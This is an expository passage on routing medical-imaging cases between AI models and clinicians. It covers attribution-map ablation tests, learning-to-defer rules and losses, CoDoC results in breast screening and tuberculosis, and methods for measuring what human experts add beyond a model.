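Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, applied this to ultrasound videos of the heart. Experts had traced the left ventricle in two frames of each video. Two models, a transformer and a convolutional network, estimated the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The convolutional network's average error was about a third lower than the transformer's.

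The researchers measured how much of each attribution map's highlighted area fell inside the tracing and compared this with random maps scored in the same way. They then replaced the ventricle with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the ultrasound image. This destroyed its structure without leaving a black hole that the model might react to. They did the same to a control region of equal size. For each case, the measure of dependence was

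*dependence* = |*change after replacing the ventricle*| − |*change after replacing the control region*|

In a further test, they replaced the area that the attribution map had highlighted outside the tracing, in case the model used something there.

| Measurement | Transformer, adults | Convolutional network, adults | Convolutional network, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the tracing, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
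| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control region | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Cases in which neither the ventricle nor the highlighted area mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| AUC of overlap for identifying cases that depended on the ventricle | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

By overlap, the two models differed by only 18% in adults, and both seemed to concentrate on the ventricle, but ablation showed a threefold difference. For most of the transformer's cases, the estimate barely depended on either the ventricle or the area its own map highlighted. Han and Kim conclude that overlap ranks the models correctly but understates the difference. The results in children are stronger evidence against overlap, because the convolutional network had a higher overlap in children than in adults but depended less on the ventricle.

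The last row of the table is the most relevant to choosing individual cases. The overlap score was barely better than chance at identifying the videos in which the ventricle mattered for the transformer, and only moderately informative for the convolutional network.

An unchanged output after ablation is poor evidence that the model ignores a region. When Han and Kim replaced the ventricle only in the two frames that the experts had traced, the transformer's estimate changed no more than when they replaced the control region. The other 30 frames still showed the ventricle, so the model could get the same information from them. Researchers who ran only this test would have concluded that the model did not use the ventricle. This kind of replacement also doesn't test whether a model infers the ventricle's movement from the surrounding muscle or uses only the ventricle's position or brightness.

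Sharma and colleagues tried a cruder version on chest X-rays by covering the relevant region with black pixels. Four models still reported the hidden abnormality in 4% to 47% of cases. They could not have used the hidden region, but they may not have used the rest of the image either, since every model also described abnormalities every time it was given no image. A low rate is also ambiguous, because a model that rarely reports abnormalities will rarely report hidden ones.

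Most ablation studies measure only the model. To measure a cue divergence, Han and Kim would also need cardiologists to estimate the ejection fraction from the altered videos. The face comparison study that let specialists uncover one feature at a time is closer to a human version of this test.

### From types of case to single cases

Makino and colleagues could describe how radiologists as a group respond to blur in soft-tissue lesions, but not whether a particular radiologist needed fine detail in a particular mammogram. Researchers can test a model on hundreds of altered versions of the same case, but a person remembers the case, and people's answers are noisy. Using more readers helps, but it can take many. Suppose blurring one mammogram lowers the share of radiologists who recognise the cancer from 80% to 60%. About 80 radiologists would have to read it, half of them seeing the blurred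 version, for the difference to be twice its standard error.

| Method | What it can establish about people | What it can establish about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the case | Reliance on a kind of information, on average for a type of case | Reliance in a single case, if the altered image is not merely unfamiliar |
| Comparing maps | Where one person looked or pointed in a single case | Where one attribution method places relevance in a single case |
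| Deleting a region | Reliance on average, if enough people read the altered cases | Reliance in a single case, if the output changes more than with a control region |

A divergence score for single cases would therefore combine a fairly precise measurement of the model with a noisy one of the person, and subtracting one from the other makes the noise worse. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that is not noise. If the two measurements vary equally and their noise is unrelated, the reliability of the difference is

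(*average reliability* − *correlation*) / (1 − *correlation*)

where the correlation is between the person's and the model's measurements across cases. Han and Kim repeated their replacements in two independent batches and found reliabilities between 0.90 and 0.98. Suppose a model's measurement has a reliability of 0.95 and a person's only 0.50. With a correlation of 0.3, the difference has a reliability of 0.61, but with a correlation of 0.6 this falls to 0.31. The more often people and models rely on the same cues, the more an apparent divergence in a single case is likely to be noise.

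Before using such a score to pick cases for review, researchers should check that it stays similar when they repeat the measurement, retrain the model or switch to another attribution method. Across three training runs of Han and Kim's transformer that differed only in their random starting point, overlap varied by 5.7%, about a third of the difference between the two models. Researchers should also check that the model diverges more from a person than two people diverge from each other on the same case. Otherwise, the score may only reflect an unusual reader.

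The most demanding test of a score is whether it predicts how answers change when someone alters the case. If the score indicates that the model relies on the edge of a mass and the radiologist doesn't, blurring the edge should change the model's answer but not the radiologist's. None of the map scores described here has passed this test for both a person and a model.

### Shortcuts and signals that people miss

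Even a perfect measurement of how people and models diverge would not show which is right. Makino and colleagues cite a skin cancer classifier, approved as a medical device in Europe, that had learned to associate surgeons' ink markings with melanoma. Its false positive rate rose by 40% in an external test. They also cite a pneumonia model that relied on differences between hospitals in how common the disease was. Such cues are shortcuts, which predict the diagnosis in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease.

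But a model can also use a real sign of disease that people overlook. The AI system that detected nearly a third of the breast cancers invisible to radiologists on mammograms probably used such signs in at least some cases. Whether researchers removed the ink from the skin photographs or the faint sign from the mammograms, the model's answer would change and the doctor's would not.

The university's announcement of the blurring experiment, published by Imaging Technology News (2022), includes both interpretations. It presents the results as a sign that combining people and AI could be valuable. It also quotes Krzysztof Geras, one of the researchers, who says the divergence "must be understood and corrected" before people can trust AI systems with life-critical decisions.

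Networks trained without the fine detail did about as well on soft-tissue lesions, so the detail was probably not a valuable sign that radiologists had missed. But it could still be a real sign of cancer that duplicates what the lesion's shape already shows, so the experiment does not establish that the detail was a shortcut.

Telling a real sign from a spurious cue requires evidence about outcomes. Researchers can test whether the cue still predicts biopsy results at other hospitals, or among patients who are otherwise alike. Neither test is conclusive. Chest drains accompany treated pneumothorax at most hospitals, so a model that relies on them could pass a test at a new hospital. A real sign that depends on fine detail could fail the same test if the new hospital's scanner has a lower resolution.

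The two explanations lead to opposite routing decisions. A case where the model has mistaken ink for melanoma should go to a dermatologist who will ignore the ink. But if the model has found a real cancer that the radiologist can't see, deferring to the radiologist would mean missing it.

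## Routing by expected accuracy

A router can avoid the question of whether an unusual cue is a shortcut or a real sign of disease, because the usual routing rule doesn't use cues at all. For each case, it compares the probability that the person would be right with the probability that the model is right. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the rule as

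defer if *P*(*person right* | *case*) ≥ *P*(*model's most likely answer right* | *case*)

Each case goes to the model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 70% and radiologists are right on 80% of similar X-rays, the case goes to a radiologist. When both probabilities are accurate, no other rule using the same information makes fewer errors on average. A model that is only 60% sure should still keep the case if the person would be right half the time, so low confidence alone is not a reason to defer. An older approach, dating back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition, lets a system reject unclear cases without accounting for how well anyone else would do on them.

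Reviews also take time, so the rule can include a cost:

defer if *P*(*person right* | *case*) − *P*(*model right* | *case*) > *cost of a review*

The penalty for consulting a reviewer is measured in errors. In one experiment, *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) counted each consultation as a twentieth of an error, so a review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by about five percentage points. A hospital may also want to weight some errors more heavily, since a missed cancer usually matters more than a false alarm.

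With a fixed review budget, the router ranks cases by expected gain (the difference on the left of the formula) and sends the highest-ranked ones until the budget runs out. An exact ranking requires having all the cases first, which Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025), in *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, call impractical for a system in use. A screening centre could perhaps rank a day's mammograms together, but an emergency department would have to apply a cutoff based on earlier cases, and the number of reviews would vary from day to day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) instead adjusts the expected gain required for review according to the reviewers' current load. The same case might go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but stay with the model when many others are waiting.

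### Training the router

Training requires past cases with both a true label and a person's answer, which together show whether the person was right. The simplest method trains two separate networks, one to predict the label and one to predict whether the person will be right, and the router compares their outputs.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, showed how to train the model and the router together. In the usual version, a single network has one output for each possible diagnosis and an extra one for "defer". The outputs are positive and add up to 1, and the system defers when "defer" is the largest. The loss for each training case, which training tries to make small, is

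*loss* = −log(*output for the true diagnosis*) − *r* × log(*output for "defer"*)

where *r* is 1 if the person was right and 0 otherwise. Every case pushes up the output for its true diagnosis, but "defer" gets a push only when the person was right. Take a type of X-ray that shows pneumonia 60% of the time and on which radiologists are right 80% of the time. The average loss is lowest when the outputs for pneumonia, no pneumonia and "defer" are in the ratio 60 : 40 : 80, or about 33%, 22% and 44%. "Defer" wins because 80 is more than 60, exactly as the rule requires.

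This loss is a substitute for the number of errors, which is what the hospital cares about. Networks learn through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment usually changes no decisions, so the error count can't be used to tell which adjustments help. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) describe direct minimisation as intractable for this reason. Minimising a good substitute also minimises errors, but this guarantee assumes a network flexible enough to represent any rule. Later work by Mozannar and others found that, with a more limited network, the early substitutes could miss an error-free router even when one exists. Mao and colleagues constructed substitutes that avoid this problem when there are several reviewers.

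Joint training lets a model with limited data or capacity concentrate on the cases people find difficult. In medicine, joint training is often impossible because regulators approve a fixed model and its manufacturer may not allow changes. The hospital can then train only the router.

### What confidence can achieve alone

In the example of 1,000 cases, the model is right on 900 and the person on 850. Suppose the person is right 85% of the time whatever the model's score, and the model is right on only half of the 100 cases where it is least confident. Sending those 100 cases to the person replaces about 50 model errors with about 15 human ones. Total errors fall from 100 to about 65, and accuracy rises from 90% to about 93.5%.

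The router in this calculation uses only the model's confidence and the person's average accuracy, with no information about the evidence either relied on. It can still exploit independent errors, as long as the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that the model is right on about 70% of the cases where it reports 70% confidence, and so on. A measure of cue divergence is worth collecting only if it improves on this baseline.

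A perfect router would reach 98.5%, so there is room for improvement. Most of the errors that better routing could still correct are among the 900 cases on which the model is more confident. The model is right on 94.4% of those and a person on 85%, so sending them all to a person would lower accuracy. To help, a cue measure would have to pick out a group of them in which the model's accuracy is below 85%. Errors in that group would have to be almost three times as common as in the 900 overall.

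Calibration matters less when the review budget is fixed and the person is equally accurate on every case. If an overconfident model assigned 95% confidence to its 100 least certain cases, they would still rank lowest, and the router would send the same cases to review. Without a budget, the router would compare that 95% with the person's 85% accuracy and send none.

The assumption that the person does equally well on every case is much less likely to hold, because people often struggle with the cases that a model finds hard. If the person were right on only 60% of the 100 deferred cases and did correspondingly better on the rest, deferral would remove ten errors instead of 35, and accuracy would reach only 91%. Error consistency (κ) for the whole set would still be only 0.10, assuming unrelated errors within each group. A small overlap in errors can therefore remove most of the benefit of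 deferral if it falls on the deferred cases.

### CoDoC, step by step

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) applies this approach to medical images, but estimates how well clinicians do at each level of the model's score. Researchers at Google and DeepMind developed the system with outside partners. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), and *Nature Medicine* published a version in 2023.

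For each past case, CoDoC needs the diagnostic model's score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease according to a biopsy or laboratory test. For a new case it needs only the score. It doesn't use the image, so it can work with a model whose internals are secret.

The hospital first chooses the score above which the model reports disease, and a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity relative to specificity. CoDoC then calculates the advantage of deferring at every possible score. Below the threshold the model would report no cancer, so deferring makes a difference only if the clinician reports one. The advantage is then

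*advantage* = λ × *C* − (1 − λ) × *H*

where *C* is the share of all cancers that have this score and that the clinician catches, and *H* is the share of all healthy women who have this score and whom the clinician recalls. Above the threshold, the benefit comes from healthy women whom the clinician clears and the harm from cancers the clinician misses. CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive.

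When the data include few cancers, these shares fluctuate from one score to the next. An earlier method searched for the pair of cutoffs that gave the best results on past cases, but in a small sample many pairs tie, and some will do badly on new patients. CoDoC smooths the score distributions before calculating the advantage, and uses a separate set of cases to decide how much to smooth them. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but smoothing helped when there were fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from.

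#### Breast screening

For the UK test, the researchers fitted CoDoC on 12,169 mammography cases, including 243 cancers, and used almost 49,000 more to choose between versions. They then tested it on 25,856 women from two English screening centres, of whom 414 had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
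| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |

For their headline result, Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC, set for specificity and deferring to two readers, with ordinary double reading. They report 25% fewer false positives at an equal rate of missed cancers, and 66% less work for clinicians, as readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The specificities in the table imply a somewhat smaller reduction in false positives of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer.

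The study also describes CoDoC with a single reader as more accurate than double reading, with only 0.15 readings per case. This claim is harder to accept because CoDoC found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers, though its specificity was slightly higher. The study counted a result as non-inferior if it was no more than five percentage points worse, which is a generous margin for cancer screening.

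CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every individual UK reader, including readers whose opinions were not used in training. It also deferred to the reader more often for women over 70, for whom the AI was much less specific than the reader, although it was not given their ages. The AI's score evidently reflected some of the difference between age groups. For women over 70, CoDoC recovered much of the lost specificity but did not outperform the reader.

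The gains were even larger in a test at a New York hospital with another manufacturer's model. CoDoC's specificity was 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for radiologists and 70.0% for the AI, and readings fell by 53%. CoDoC and the radiologists both had a sensitivity of 96.7%, but the 7,074 test examinations included only about 30 cancers, of which each detected 29.

#### Tuberculosis

The tuberculosis data came from 23,954 people at three centres in Dhaka. Each had a chest X-ray and a genetic test for the bacterium, and the genetic test served as the reference. Five commercial AI products and a group of radiologists judged from the X-ray alone who needed the test. For three of the products, CoDoC raised specificity by 2.7, 1.7 and 5.0 percentage points without a noticeable loss of sensitivity, but this required one human reading for every three or four people.

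CoDoC brought no real improvement for the two strongest products. Specificity rose by two or three points, but sensitivity fell by about one, and a stricter threshold on the AI alone could have produced much the same tradeoff. To see whether a better router could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC directly on the test cases and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even with these advantages, it hardly outperformed the two products.

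A router that uses only the score cannot distinguish between cases with the same score. The radiologists may have been right on many cases that the products got wrong, but the router could not pick these out if they were scattered among cases with the same scores that the products got right. It would need other information to find them, which a measure of cues might provide.

All these results come from past records, in which the clinicians had read the images without the AI. Dvijotham and colleagues say prospective studies must confirm the benefit. The MASAI trial was prospective and also routed by score, but it did not test decisions by a model alone.

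### New reviewers, several reviewers and limited time

CoDoC treats all readers as one average reader, which wastes information if some are much better than others at certain diagnoses. A router that adapts to a new reviewer has to learn that person's abilities quickly. *Learning to Defer to a Population*, an early solution from 2024, trains the router to adjust to a new reviewer using a small set of that person's answers.

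According to *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* (2026), such methods can fail on reviewers who differ from those in training, because the methods learn patterns tied to particular diagnoses. For example, if every reviewer in training who was good at recognising fractures was poor at recognising pneumonia, the router might predict the same of a new reviewer. The paper proposes a router that receives only the reviewer's estimated skill at the model's top-ranked diagnosis, and not which diagnosis that is. This router did better with unfamiliar reviewers on medical images and on photographs labelled by real people.

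A reviewer's accuracy is hard to estimate from a small set of answers. If a reviewer gets 17 of 20 cases right, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from roughly 64% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether they would beat a model that is right on 80%. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) reduces this problem by matching each new person to one of a few profiles of typical mistakes, such as confusing horses with deer. It uses the match for fusion, but a deferral system could use it too.

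With several reviewers, the router can choose the one most likely to be right. The obvious training method gives the network a "defer" output for each reviewer, but these outputs compete with the outputs for the diagnoses. Under the loss described earlier, the diagnoses get about 53% of the total output with one reviewer who is right 90% of the time, but only 10% with ten such reviewers. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) traces several failures to this competition, including worse results as the number of reviewers grows and a tendency to ignore specialists in rare conditions. It proposes estimating each reviewer's usefulness separately from the diagnosis.

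Collecting every reviewer's answers on every training case is also expensive. Nguyen and colleagues treat missing answers as unknowns and estimate them during training. In a test with two simulated reviewers, average accuracy across all workloads fell from 75.4% with complete answers to 71.2% with 70% of the answers missing. A simpler method reached 67.7% with the same share missing. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a method that doesn't require training a router. The method lists the answers that the model cannot rule out and, if more than one remains, sends the case to the reviewer who is best at telling them apart. When data were scarce, it matched or outperformed trained routers while using up to 91.3% fewer expert labels.

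Always choosing the best reviewer overloads that person. Nguyen and colleagues measured how much worse the results are when reviewers share the work equally. They used tissue images, three reviewers with accuracies of 91%, 87% and 99%, and a model with an accuracy of 82%.

| Workload | 91% reviewer | 87% reviewer | 99% reviewer | Model | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 16.5% of cases | 12.1% | 46.3% | 25.1% | 97.4% |
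| Shared equally | 26.5% of cases | 23.1% | 26.4% | 24.1% | 96.4% |

Nguyen and colleagues consider the loss small and recommend equal workloads. But errors rise by about 40%, from 2.6% of cases to 3.7%. Equal workloads lowered accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points when only the two weaker reviewers, who are closer in ability, shared the work. The calculation also assumes that the best reviewer stays 99% accurate while reading almost half of all cases. As a warning, Nguyen and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a wrong diagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, compared with an average of 50.

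Reviewers' accuracy can change even without such extremes. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their router learns how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes during a session and tracks whether recent answers were right. It raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a router that ignored time, in tests on small photographs of everyday objects with simulated reviewers modelled on three real people. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the real people's answers, though the smallest could have been due to chance.

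On chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.837, but the radiologist was simulated and the researchers had deliberately exaggerated the changes in accuracy. In the photograph test, withholding all feedback about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. So most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern, which a hospital could estimate from its own records if its reviewers are reasonably consistent from day to day.

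### Confident errors

A model's confidence doesn't help the router when the model is confident in a wrong answer. A model that treats chest drains as a sign of pneumothorax might diagnose pneumothorax with 98% confidence in a patient whose lung has re-expanded but whose drain is still in place. Because 98% is higher than the radiologist's usual accuracy of 85%, the router leaves the case with the model.

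*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising a confidence threshold never lowers the model's accuracy on the cases it keeps if, and only if, there are no "inversion zones", which are ranges of scores where the model is more accurate than it is on the cases above them. Suppose that in the example, 40 of the 50 errors outside the deferred group are among the model's 100 most confident cases. The model is then right on 60% of those cases and on almost 99% of the 800 in the middle. A hospital that doubled its review budget and sent the 100 next least confident cases would replace about one model error with 15 human ones. Sending the 100 most confident cases instead would cut another 25 errors and bring accuracy to 96%.

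CoDoC could learn to do that, because it estimates the advantage separately at each score and doesn't assume that high scores are safe. But past cases would have to include enough of these errors, and the errors would have to cluster at particular scores. Doku's condition also concerns only the model. Even a model without inversion zones may be least confident on cases where the person would do even worse.

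Some clinical evidence suggests that warnings about unreliable scores can help. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a mammogram system that marks the AI's prediction as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain. Radiologists should rely on their own judgment when the prediction is uncertain. Sensitivity was 95% with the system (93% according to the article's summary), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, with no significant difference in specificity. However, when radiologists without AI cleared a woman, they were right only 66.4% of the time. That figure is above 99% in ordinary screening, so the sample must have contained an unusually high proportion of cancers. The system also advises radiologists rather than deciding who handles each case, so the result doesn't show that it could safely leave cases to the model.

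### Shifted data

A router's estimates are based on the patients, equipment and reviewers in its training data. Suppose the hospital in the example buys a new scanner, and the model's accuracy falls from 94.4% to 80% on the 900 cases it keeps, while its scores look the same as before. Because the scores don't reveal the drop, the router still sends only 100 cases to the person. The system used to be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it now makes 195 errors in total, compared with the 150 the person would make alone.

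Doku found a similar failure in film recommendations. When uncertainty came from a lack of data, such as with new users, abstaining on low-confidence cases improved accuracy almost steadily. When viewers' tastes had changed over time, confidence based on the number of past ratings was no more dependable than abstaining at random. Disagreement between several models was a better warning sign, but not completely reliable. Training a classifier to recognise the cases that the system gets badly wrong didn't solve the problem either, as its AUC fell from about 0.71 on the original data to about 0.62 on shifted data. The mechanism applies beyond film ratings, including to radiology, because having many past examples is little help once the situation has changed.

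Retraining only the router can recover some of the accuracy lost when a model is used at a new site. Dvijotham and colleagues tested a mammography model at a US screening centre whose patients were not in its training data, and its accuracy dropped. After they refitted the router, CoDoC, on local cases, it achieved a sensitivity of 56.9%, compared with 50.0% for the radiologists at a similar specificity, and reduced readings by 55%. The radiologists could also consult layered images that the model never received. The refitting used 8,783 local cases, of which 139 were cancers. At the detection rates in the MASAI trial, a centre would have to screen more than 20,000 women to find that many.

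## Routing by differences in evidence

A router that relies on confidence cannot find the errors a model makes confidently. Knowing that a person and a model rely on different evidence might help, but only if the person's answers contain information that the model's lack and the router can tell in which cases they do. Several studies have found that doctors add information. No published study appears to have compared a router that uses a measure of cue divergence with one that uses confidence alone, so it is still unknown whether such a measure can pick the right cases.

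### Swapping doctors' decisions

Doctors can add information even when a simple formula is more accurate than they are. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) tested for this with 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians have to decide whether to admit these patients. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score estimates a patient's risk from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. It doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse and which a physician can ask about.

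The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within 30 days. By this standard, the physicians made the right decision for 55% of patients, because they admitted 86% when only about 42% had a bad outcome. Admitting only patients with a score above 7 would have been right for 79%, but it would have missed 27% of the bad outcomes, compared with about 1% for the physicians.

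To test whether the physicians used anything beyond the nine facts, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical, or nearly so, on all nine. They gave each pair a 50% chance of having its two physicians' decisions swapped, while leaving the outcomes in place. They then counted the errors in the altered data and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. If the physicians had used only the nine facts, the decisions within each pair would be interchangeable, and the real data should contain about as many errors as the altered data. The p-value is the share of altered datasets with fewer errors than the real one, with ties decided at random.

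A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. Of the 1,808 pairs, 70 met both conditions. The physicians had admitted the right patient in 66 of them and the wrong one in four, while guessing would have given about 35 of each. Some of these pairs were not exact matches, but the 1,000 closest pairs all were, and among those the physicians were right in 42 and wrong in two. With only 100 pairs, they were right in five and wrong in one, too few to rule out chance (p = 0.061).

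The result means that the physicians used information missing from the nine facts as the score records them. This information need not be something only a person could know. For example, the score reduces haemoglobin to a few levels, so a physician may have looked at the exact value. However, the researchers report similar results with other definitions of the inputs. Admission may also affect the outcome, since a patient already in hospital can get urgent treatment more easily. At these hospitals, a different specialist usually decided on that treatment, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

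The test's main drawback for routing is that it gives one result for the whole sample and doesn't identify which patients a physician should see. It also needs near-identical cases, which are easy to find when patients are described by nine coarse facts but not when they are described by X-rays. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advising, where it checks whether advisers' actions predict students' later results better than administrative data alone. This version also needs comparable cases.

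### Groups that no model can tell apart

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replaced identical cases with groups of cases that look alike to a whole class of models. The class might be eight particular neural networks, or every decision tree up to a certain size. A group qualifies if, for every model in the class,

|*covariance of the model's prediction and the outcome within the group*| ≤ α

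where α is a small number. Knowing which group a patient belongs to may be very informative, but within the group no model's predictions are more than weakly related to who has the disease. If a person's answers are related to it, the person is adding something that the whole class of models lacks.

The method sorts all cases into such groups and then, in each group, fits a straight line that predicts the outcome from the person's answer. The researchers proved that

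*error of the fitted line* + 4 × *covariance*² ≤ *error of any model in the class* + 2α

where the errors are mean squared errors and the covariance is between the person's answer and the outcome. Suppose half the patients in a group have the disease, and a doctor diagnoses it in half of them and is right 70% of the time. If α is 0, the best any model can do is to give everyone a 50% risk, for an error of 0.25. The covariance is 0.10, so the doctor's answers reduce the error by at least 0.04, to 0.21.

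The medical test used eight models from a public competition and 500 chest X-rays. The task was to recognise atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. The majority opinion of five radiologists served as the reference label, and three other radiologists were the test readers. Overall, the three did about as well as the models. But all eight models reported atelectasis on the same 148 X-rays, so none of them could tell those patients apart. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

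| Reader | Atelectasis recognised (of 106) | Healthy lungs recognised (of 42) | Right answers (of 148) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 106 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 107 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 97 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 107 |

Deferring this whole group to the first or third radiologist would have gained one right answer, and deferring it to the second would have lost nine. Alur and colleagues conclude that the radiologists outperformed every model on this group, which is true on their measure, a correlation between answers and outcomes, because a model that always gives the same answer scores zero.

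The radiologists' information would have been more useful for fusion. When the first radiologist agreed with the models, 79% of the patients had atelectasis, and when the radiologist disagreed, 49% did. A disagreement therefore left the diagnosis about as likely as not, which could be a good reason to order another test but isn't a reason to replace the model's answer with the radiologist's.

The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so any extra information came from the image, not the patient's history. Some of that apparent information may be an artefact, since other radiologists had set the labels from the same images and could have made the same mistakes. The grouping used the models' yes-or-no answers rather than their confidence scores, which might have separated some of the 148 patients. The result therefore doesn't show that the groups work better than confidence scores. The models date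 from 2021 or earlier, and newer models might leave a smaller group.

A follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024), turned the groups into routing rules for the patients with bleeding. Exact matching had split 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a few people. The researchers instead grouped patients using the class of all decision trees with up to three successive splits, which produced seven groups, each covering a range of predicted risk. Physicians' decisions were still related to outcomes within these groups. But adding those decisions lowered the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136 on 724 patients held back for testing, a difference that could be due to chance.

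A hospital could admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the physician, so there are 2,187 possible rules across the groups. One rule sent a single group to physicians and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of the patients who had a bad outcome and 53.6% of those who didn't, compared with 99.7% and 77.0% for physicians deciding alone. Alur and colleagues caution that guidelines call for admitting at least 99% of patients who have a bad outcome.

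A simpler rule, admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford Score above 2 without consulting a physician, would have caught 97% of bad outcomes among all 3,617 patients and admitted 57% of the other patients. The routing rule's advantage is therefore about three percentage points in unnecessary admissions. This probably overstates the advantage, since the researchers compared the rules on the same patients whose results they reported. Because the groups are ranges of a risk score, the routing rule also works much like CoDoC and doesn't require measuring cues.

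### How much a person's answer is worth

Covariance reveals that a person adds information but not how much better the decisions could become. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure this directly:

*value of the person's answer* = *best payoff using both answers* − *best payoff using the model's answer alone*

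The payoff is whatever the hospital wants to maximise, such as accurate risk estimates. To calculate how much the person's answer adds to the model's, researchers train one predictor on the model's answers and another on both parties' answers, then compare the decisions based on each. The result is an upper limit, because it assumes that somebody combines the answers perfectly. Training the first predictor on the person's answers instead shows how much the model's answer adds to the person's.

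A model's accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to this value. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that benchmarks measure the worth of a model's answer by itself, while the value to a person depends on the worth of the model's answer and the person's answer together. A model can become more accurate by learning things the person already knew, without becoming more useful to that person.

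Guo and colleagues applied their measure to chest X-rays, using radiologists' written reports and five image models to predict the results of two blood tests for heart problems. For all five models, the reports and the model each added information the other lacked. Mistakes shared with other radiologists might explain the result of the atelectasis study, but they can't explain this one, because the outcome came from a laboratory. But a written report contains much more than a yes-or-no answer, and the radiologist who wrote it may have known why the patient needed the X-ray.

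The same calculation can show which cues people and models have each neglected. In a test of spotting faked videos, Guo and colleagues calculated how much a list of visible features would add to people's answers and to an AI model's. A flickering face would have added more to the people's answers than to the model's, which suggests people had made less use of it. Unlike a comparison of attention maps, this method counts a cue only if it helps predict the outcome. But it works on averages, and someone must list the possible cues in advance.

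People often leave much of the available information unused. In the video test, the AI's predictions carried about 65% of the total information value and people's own answers about 15%. Answers people gave after seeing the AI's prediction carried only about 30%. Campagner and colleagues describe a related "dominance trap", in which an AI is much stronger than the experts, who fail to recognise the cases it gets wrong.

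Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure predicts how much a model helps people. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with one of two equally accurate models. One model used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, so its predictions could add more to people's own estimates. It reduced people's average error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other model. When the display highlighted the features that supplied the extra information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points, respectively. The experiment tested advice rather than routing, but it suggests that a model's extra information helps people little unless they know which features supply it.

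### Adding a divergence score to a router

A router has to decide before the person has answered, so it needs an estimate of the person's value in each new case. A divergence score could enter as one more input to the usual calculation:

*expected gain* = *P*(*person right* | *confidence, divergence*) − *P*(*model right* | *confidence, divergence*)

The first step is to estimate which cues the person would probably use. For X-rays, a natural choice is a model that predicts where radiologists look. Judges thought that 13 of 20 eye-movement paths generated by the system in *Multimodal Learning and Cognitive Processes in Radiology* (2024) resembled a human's. However, that system uses the radiology report as well as the image, and the report hasn't been written yet when a router has to decide. GazeX, the gaze-trained model in *Seeing Through Experts Eyes*, writes reports itself and sometimes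 includes findings that only one of several radiologists mentioned. Predicted gaze, like real gaze, also doesn't establish which cues a person relies on, because people can look at something without relying on it.

Next, the system compares the person's likely cues with the model's. It can measure the model's cues more precisely by altering the case. Finally, it fits the score to past outcomes. Each past case gets a value of 1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the model was right and 0 otherwise, and the router learns to predict that value from confidence and divergence. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) includes this kind of regression, without the divergence score, among its standard comparison methods.

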